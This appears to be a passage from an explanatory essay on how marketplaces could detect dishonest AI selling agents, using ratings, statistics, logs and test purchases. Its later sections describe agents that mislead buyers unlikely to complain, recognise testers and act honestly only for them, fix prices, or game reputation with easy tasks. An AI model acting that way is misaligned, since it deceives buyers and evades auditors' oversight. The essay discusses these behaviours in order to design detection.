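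The identifier is permanent, but an agent's owner can edit the description attached to it or transfer it to someone else, so a dishonest person could acquire an identifier with a good record. An owner whose agent has a bad record can register a new one. One person can also create many client accounts and praise their own agent, so under the standard, users choose which clients' feedback to count. A marketplace that had already verified its buyers could make that choice more easily than a stranger.

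Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose separate records for different kinds of work. They designed the system for software engineering and haven't tested it. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, plus ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by human experts. A single score would favor the first agent for an important security audit. The proposed system would choose the second because it would ignore the debugging and give more weight to the experts' checks.

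A selling agent could likewise have separate records for accurate descriptions, prices and refunds. The price record would have to come from sellers' feedback or from comparing sales of similar goods, because buyers rarely complain that a price is too low. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to pass known tests without being competent, and that the people who check the work may collude with them.

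An agent's record also depends on whom it works for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent's reputation may be unfairly damaged when it faithfully carries out a malicious person's instructions. Suppose a truthful agent handles 1,000 sales and draws bad ratings on 2% of them when its sellers are honest. Now suppose 100 of those sales come from a dishonest seller who always types "new battery" when the battery is worn. If 60% of that seller's buyers leave a bad rating, the agent's total rises from 20 to 78. Its rate is then 7.8%, worse than the 5% in an earlier example of an agent that makes up claims by itself.

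Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents question doubtful requests, refuse some of them, and undergo audits that distinguish an agent's failures from its user's bad instructions. An agent selling a laptop can't inspect the battery, but it could ask the seller for a screenshot of the battery report before advertising a new battery. An audit could then compare the screenshot and notes with the listing. The platform would need to store these records itself, since the seller and the developer would each have a reason to blame the other.

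Agents with their own ratings might also avoid sellers who could lower those ratings. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build up a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A company that offers selling agents might turn away people selling old laptops, even honest people, because old laptops draw more complaints. Comparing agents only on similar goods would reduce this temptation. Rivals could also damage an agent's record by buying from its sellers and filing false complaints.

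### What a record means after an update

Suppose an agent has 990 good ratings out of 1,000, and its developer then switches to a model that draws bad ratings on 5% of sales. After another 100 sales, the combined record would be about 98.6% positive, down from 99%. A separate record for the new version would be about 95% positive, a much clearer warning.

Starting every version from zero would let a developer escape a bad record by changing the version number, much like opening a new account. A platform could instead show the current version's ratings next to the developer's longer history, including how often past updates made things worse. In the design by Chishti and colleagues, each entry records the agent, the task, the result, the type and strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty, but not the model version. Their system gives recent results more weight, but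 this helps only after the new version has dealt with some customers.

Sellers' instructions cause a similar problem. If every change to the instructions counted as a new agent, 10,000 sellers would have 10,000 agents, most with too few sales to judge. Grouping agents by product and model version would provide enough data, and each seller's own rating would still reflect the instructions they added.

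A platform could test whether an update has made an agent less honest before any new ratings come in. It could give the old and new versions the same thousand sets of sellers' notes and check each listing for claims the notes don't support. If the old version added such claims to 10 listings and the new one to 50, the platform could hold back the update before any buyer saw those listings. Haggling is harder to test this way, because each reply from a buyer depends on the agent's last offer.

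## What ratings miss: comparisons with independent measures, and a calculation

Even if a platform recorded which agent handled every sale, its ratings would reflect only what buyers noticed and chose to report. Researchers estimate how much ratings miss by comparing them with something buyers don't control, such as a laboratory test, a death rate or the bill for repairing a fault the researchers planted. These comparisons don't involve AI selling agents, but they give a rough idea of how well ratings could expose a dishonest one.

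### Product ratings and laboratory tests

De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared Amazon users' ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets and smoke alarms, with test scores from the product-testing organization Consumer Reports. Of two products, the one with the higher rating performed better only 57% of the time, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). A shopper who made 100 such choices by rating would pick the better product about seven more times than one who tossed a coin.

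Larger gaps in ratings were only slightly more informative. When two products differed by more than one star, the higher-rated one did better in the tests 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. Ratings agreed better with the tests when more people had rated the product, but ratings didn't predict resale prices.

Other marketing researchers objected. In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson argued that reviews are often a great help in estimating quality, that shoppers decide how to combine reviews with other sources, and that few people use Consumer Reports. Kozinets pointed out that test scores cover a narrow slice of what consumers experience. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Star wars*, accepted Kozinets's point but maintained that objective performance matters. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for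 the Stars?*, later replicated the weak match between ratings and test scores.

Simonson's objection is stronger for headphones, where looks and comfort count, than for a laptop battery that lasts fifty minutes. But ratings may be better at exposing false listings than at ranking helmets. Hardly any buyers can compare how well two helmets protect them in a crash, but a laptop buyer can check the laptop against its listing.

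Price can distort ratings too. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes six experiments from 2025 in which people judged products more harshly as the price rose, and readers of the ratings didn't allow for this. De Langhe and colleagues had found the opposite on Amazon, where expensive products got higher ratings than cheaper ones of the same tested quality, perhaps because of their brands. If buyers of secondhand goods behave like the people in the experiments, ratings will favor agents that sell too cheaply.

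### Surgeons' ratings and their patients' deaths

Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked up 614 heart surgeons in the five US states that publish surgeons' death rates. They compared each surgeon's online rating with the share of bypass patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates averaged 4.4 stars, and so did the quarter with the highest. The correlation was −0.06, too weak to distinguish from chance.

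However, both measures were noisy, so a modest link between ratings and skill could have gone undetected. The typical surgeon had four reviews, and only 13 surgeons averaged below three stars. About 1.7% of patients died, so a surgeon with 100 patients would expect to lose one or two, and chance could easily double that number.

Lu and Rui (2018), in *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, did find a link between surgeons' ratings and patient deaths, using Florida hospital records from 2013. In the raw data, surgeons with higher ratings had higher patient death rates. Lu explains in Purdue University's *Study by Krannert prof Susan Lu* (2018) that very sick patients tend to avoid surgeons with low ratings. Lu and Rui therefore studied patients who arrived through the emergency department, and tried to correct for health differences the records didn't show. Among those patients, death rates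 were significantly higher for surgeons with fewer than four stars than for surgeons with better ratings or none.

The wider evidence is mixed as well. *Web-Based Physician Ratings for California Physicians on Probation* cites several studies in which hospitals with better ratings had fewer deaths and infections. But *Assessing extremely negative online patient reviews and complaints of musculoskeletal oncology surgeons* cites research on doctors in the worst quarter of their specialty by performance. Between 5% and 32% of them were also in the worst quarter by ratings, and chance alone would put 25% there.

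Lu and Rui note that patients and families can see the results of heart surgery fairly well. That makes surgery an easier case for ratings than an unnecessary motherboard repair.

### Repair shops and a planted fault

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested almost exactly that situation. They bought twelve identical refurbished laptops and loosened the memory modules so that the machines wouldn't start. A repairer who opened the laptop would see the problem at once and could fix it by pushing the modules back in. A high bill was therefore a reasonable sign of cheating, though an ordinary customer wouldn't have recognized it.

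In a Berlin study, people posing as customers visited 58 shops that had at least three online reviews. Shops with below-median ratings charged €59.52 on average, and the rest charged €43.48. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that ratings can be informative even for a credence good. The simulated market for expert services gave little reason to expect this.

It isn't obvious why honest shops got more stars when customers couldn't judge the repair. Two assistants read about 3,000 reviews and found that stars depended heavily on whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards. Kerschbamer and colleagues infer that shops that visibly treat customers well also cheat them less in ways they can't detect. Price may explain part of the pattern, since customers saw the bill and gave more stars to shops they called cheap. But in an earlier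 round of visits in other cities, poorly rated shops raised their prices the most when a customer suggested a wrong diagnosis or a high price limit, which looks more like exploitation than ordinary high prices.

The link between friendliness and honesty may not hold for AI agents. A rude mechanic may also be dishonest, but developers train models, including ones that invent claims, to be polite to everyone. If every agent is polite, buyers can't use politeness to judge which ones are honest.

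An experiment with AI shopping assistants gives some support to this worry. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used search. Yet chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search users were.

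The Berlin results also depended on which reviews the researchers counted. Yelp's software recommended only 23% of the shops' Yelp reviews as reliable. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more positive reviews that Yelp didn't recommend charged more, as one would expect if some of those were fake.

### How many sales it takes to notice a change

Ratings can also fail because the signal is too faint. Suppose a developer updates an agent and it starts misleading some buyers. The number of sales that must pass before complaints reveal the change depends on the complaint rate before the update, q₀, and the rate after it, q₁:

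q₁ = q₀ + m · s · c

Here m is the share of buyers the agent misleads, s is the share of those who notice, and c is the share of those who notice and then complain. The number of sales needed is roughly

n = [1.645 · √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84 · √(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₁ − q₀)²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real change.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of honest sales draw a complaint and the agent starts misleading 10% of buyers. If 30% of the misled buyers notice and 40% of those complain, the complaint rate rises by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 1.2 percentage points, to 2.2%. The formula gives 0.082 / 0.012², or about 570 sales, by which point the agent has misled about 57 people. Over those sales, an honest agent would have drawn about six complaints and this one about thirteen, so the alarm would go off at around ten complaints.

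If only 3% of misled buyers notice, the rate rises to 1.12%. The formula then gives 0.064 / 0.0012², or about 44,000 sales and 4,400 misled buyers.

The number grows this fast because complaints about honest sales vary by chance, and this variation in the complaint rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of sales. Detecting a rise one-tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as many sales. In general, the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the share who notice. The exact ratio here is 77 rather than 100 because the complaint rate varies more when it is higher, which makes the 30% case a little harder than this rule implies.

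Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of which figure is more realistic. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, 22.3% of people reported noticing any steering, and that fell to 14.6% when the researchers also told it to hide what it was doing.

| Share of misled buyers who notice | Complaint rate | Sales needed | Buyers misled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2% | 570 | 57 |
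| 22.3% (open promotion) | 1.9% | 970 | 97 |
| 14.6% (hidden promotion) | 1.6% | 2,100 | 210 |
| 3% | 1.12% | 44,000 | 4,400 |

Promoting a book differs from lying about a battery, and a dead battery is easier to notice than biased promotion. But the researchers asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias, which marketplaces rarely do.

The 40% complaint rate may also be too high, given how many unhappy eBay buyers stayed silent. If 30% of misled buyers notice but only 7% of those complain, the test needs about 15,000 sales. Rare lies also take longer to find. If an agent misleads 1% of buyers and 30% of those notice, the test needs the same 44,000 sales, and by then the agent has misled 440 people.

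### Pooling sales by agent

Someone who sells twenty items a year would take more than 28 years to make 570 sales. A platform can detect the change sooner by combining the records of everyone who uses the same agent. If 100 sellers make 50 sales each, it has 5,000 sales to test. If 30% of misled buyers notice, the platform would probably detect the change after about six sales per seller. If only 3% notice, it has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the change with 5,000 sales, and would need about 880 such sellers instead of 100. With 5,000 sales, the test is reliable only if at least about 9% of misled buyers notice.

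Pooling shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of people misled before the agent is detected. It also works only if the platform knows which agent handled each sale. If it doesn't know, and the agent handles 5% of the site's sales, complaints across the site rise by only 0.06 percentage points, even with 30% of misled buyers noticing. Detecting that rise would take about 173,000 sales, and the agent would have misled around 870 people instead of 57.

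These figures apply only if the platform knows the honest complaint rate. If it has to estimate that rate from an equal number of sales by other agents, it needs about 1,350 sales in each group instead of 570. The goods in the two groups must also be similar. Comparing each seller's sales before and after the update would help with this.

More data can't fix every problem. If complaints rise from 1% to 1.12%, the cause could be a careless new courier or an agent whose lies 3% of victims notice, and the platform can't tell which from the figures. A platform that tests 1,000 honest agents will also get about 50 false alarms, so an alarm is a reason to investigate an agent, not to ban it.

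### Treating likely reviewers better

So far the agent has misled buyers at random. An agent that could guess which buyers write reviews might treat them well and mislead the rest. It could guess from how a buyer writes, or from the buyer's reviews of other sellers if the site shows them.

Human sellers already adjust their behavior to small clues. In the first round of Kerschbamer and colleagues' study, shops charged an average of €38.21 when a customer offered no diagnosis. When the customer's email wrongly blamed the main board, the average was €67.10, even excluding one bill for €450. Most of the repairers the researchers later surveyed said a wrong guess wouldn't lengthen the job, so the shops were probably responding to a sign that the customer would accept a bigger bill. An AI agent could find similar signs in every message.

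An agent can hide misconduct very effectively by misleading buyers who seldom complain. Suppose it still misleads 10% of buyers and 30% of them still notice, but only 4% of those who notice complain, instead of 40%. The complaint rate is again 1.12%, and detecting the misconduct takes 44,000 sales. The agent's rating could even rise if it gave faster replies and easier refunds to buyers who are likely to leave reviews.

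An agent that learns from ratings gets no reward for treating silent buyers well, so it might drift towards neglecting them even if no developer intended it. This is speculation, but a platform could guard against it by surveying buyers picked at random after the sale, so that the agent couldn't predict who would be asked. Surveys can uncover problems that buyers noticed but didn't report, though not problems they never noticed.

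### Harms that no buyer reports

If no buyer notices the harm, q₁ equals q₀ and the formula divides by zero, so no number of sales is enough. Price-fixing like the agents' in the vending simulations comes close to this case.

A platform does have other data on prices. If 100 sellers who use the same agent all raise the price of a phone charger from $10 to $13 in one week, and other sellers don't, the platform has good reason to read the agents' messages to one another. It may find an agreement there, but it may not, because agents that run on the same model could arrive at the same price without discussing it, or their sellers could share a wholesaler who has raised prices.

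Buyers don't report an agent that sells too cheaply either, but a platform could find one by adapting the comparison Anthropic made in Project Deal. It could have two agents sell the same laptop to the same simulated buyer many times, and check which one settles for less. Real buyers may bargain differently, so the test would help identify an agent's weaknesses but wouldn't measure what any seller lost.

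### Logs, test purchases and their cost

An auditor who knows the truth about an item doesn't need buyers to notice that they were misled. If an agent misleads 10% of buyers at random, an auditor who makes 16 test purchases has an 81% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). Detecting it as reliably from complaints takes 570 sales if 30% of buyers notice, and 44,000 if 3% do.

Sixteen laptops are expensive, but the platform can resell them. If a technician charges $60 to inspect each one and the platform loses $40 on each resale, the test costs $1,600, or 32 cents per sale for an agent with 5,000 sales. If an agent misleads only 1% of buyers, the platform needs about 160 purchases for a similar chance of success, and the test costs $16,000.

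Kerschbamer and colleagues' costs were of the same order. Their twelve laptops were worth about €6,500 in total and were reused from shop to shop. The 58 repairs in Berlin cost roughly €3,000, not counting pay for the people who carried the laptops in.

A platform could spend less on technicians by planting the fault itself, as the researchers did. One employee would give the agent a laptop to sell and type "battery lasts fifty minutes". Another would pose as a buyer and ask about the battery. Both employees would know the right answer, and nobody would have to buy anything.

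Checking logs costs even less. If an auditor paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to check one sale's messages and listing against the seller's notes and the agent's instructions, each sale costs $5 to check, and 160 sales cost $800.

| Method | Illustrative cost | Harm it can reveal | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | $5 per sale | Claims the seller never made; written price agreements | Lies that the seller typed |
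| Planted sale | Staff time | Invented claims; giving in too easily on price | Conduct the agent reserves for real buyers |
| Test purchase and inspection | $100 per laptop | False descriptions, whoever wrote them | Price-fixing; a past repair that wasn't needed |
| Repeated simulated sales | Computing time | Regularly accepting low prices | Mistakes that only real buyers provoke |

Selective treatment is a problem for test purchases too. If the agent misleads only people who seem unlikely to write reviews, testers need accounts that look like those people's, with ordinary purchases and few or no reviews. Some models in the vending simulations suspected that their customers weren't real, and an agent that recognizes a tester could be honest just for that sale. Auditors can avoid this problem by reading logs of real sales, if they choose which logs to read after the sales are made.

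But Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs. The platform can easily keep messages that pass through it. An outside developer would have to hand over the agent's instructions, and could alter them first unless the platform required a copy at the time of each sale. Logs also contain home addresses and private conversations, so auditors would need strict limits on what they keep, and hiding personal details before anyone reads the files would add to the $5.

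A platform with a limited budget could send most of its testers to agents whose pooled complaints have started to rise. It should also send some to agents with clean records, because an agent that cheats only people who won't complain will have a clean record too.
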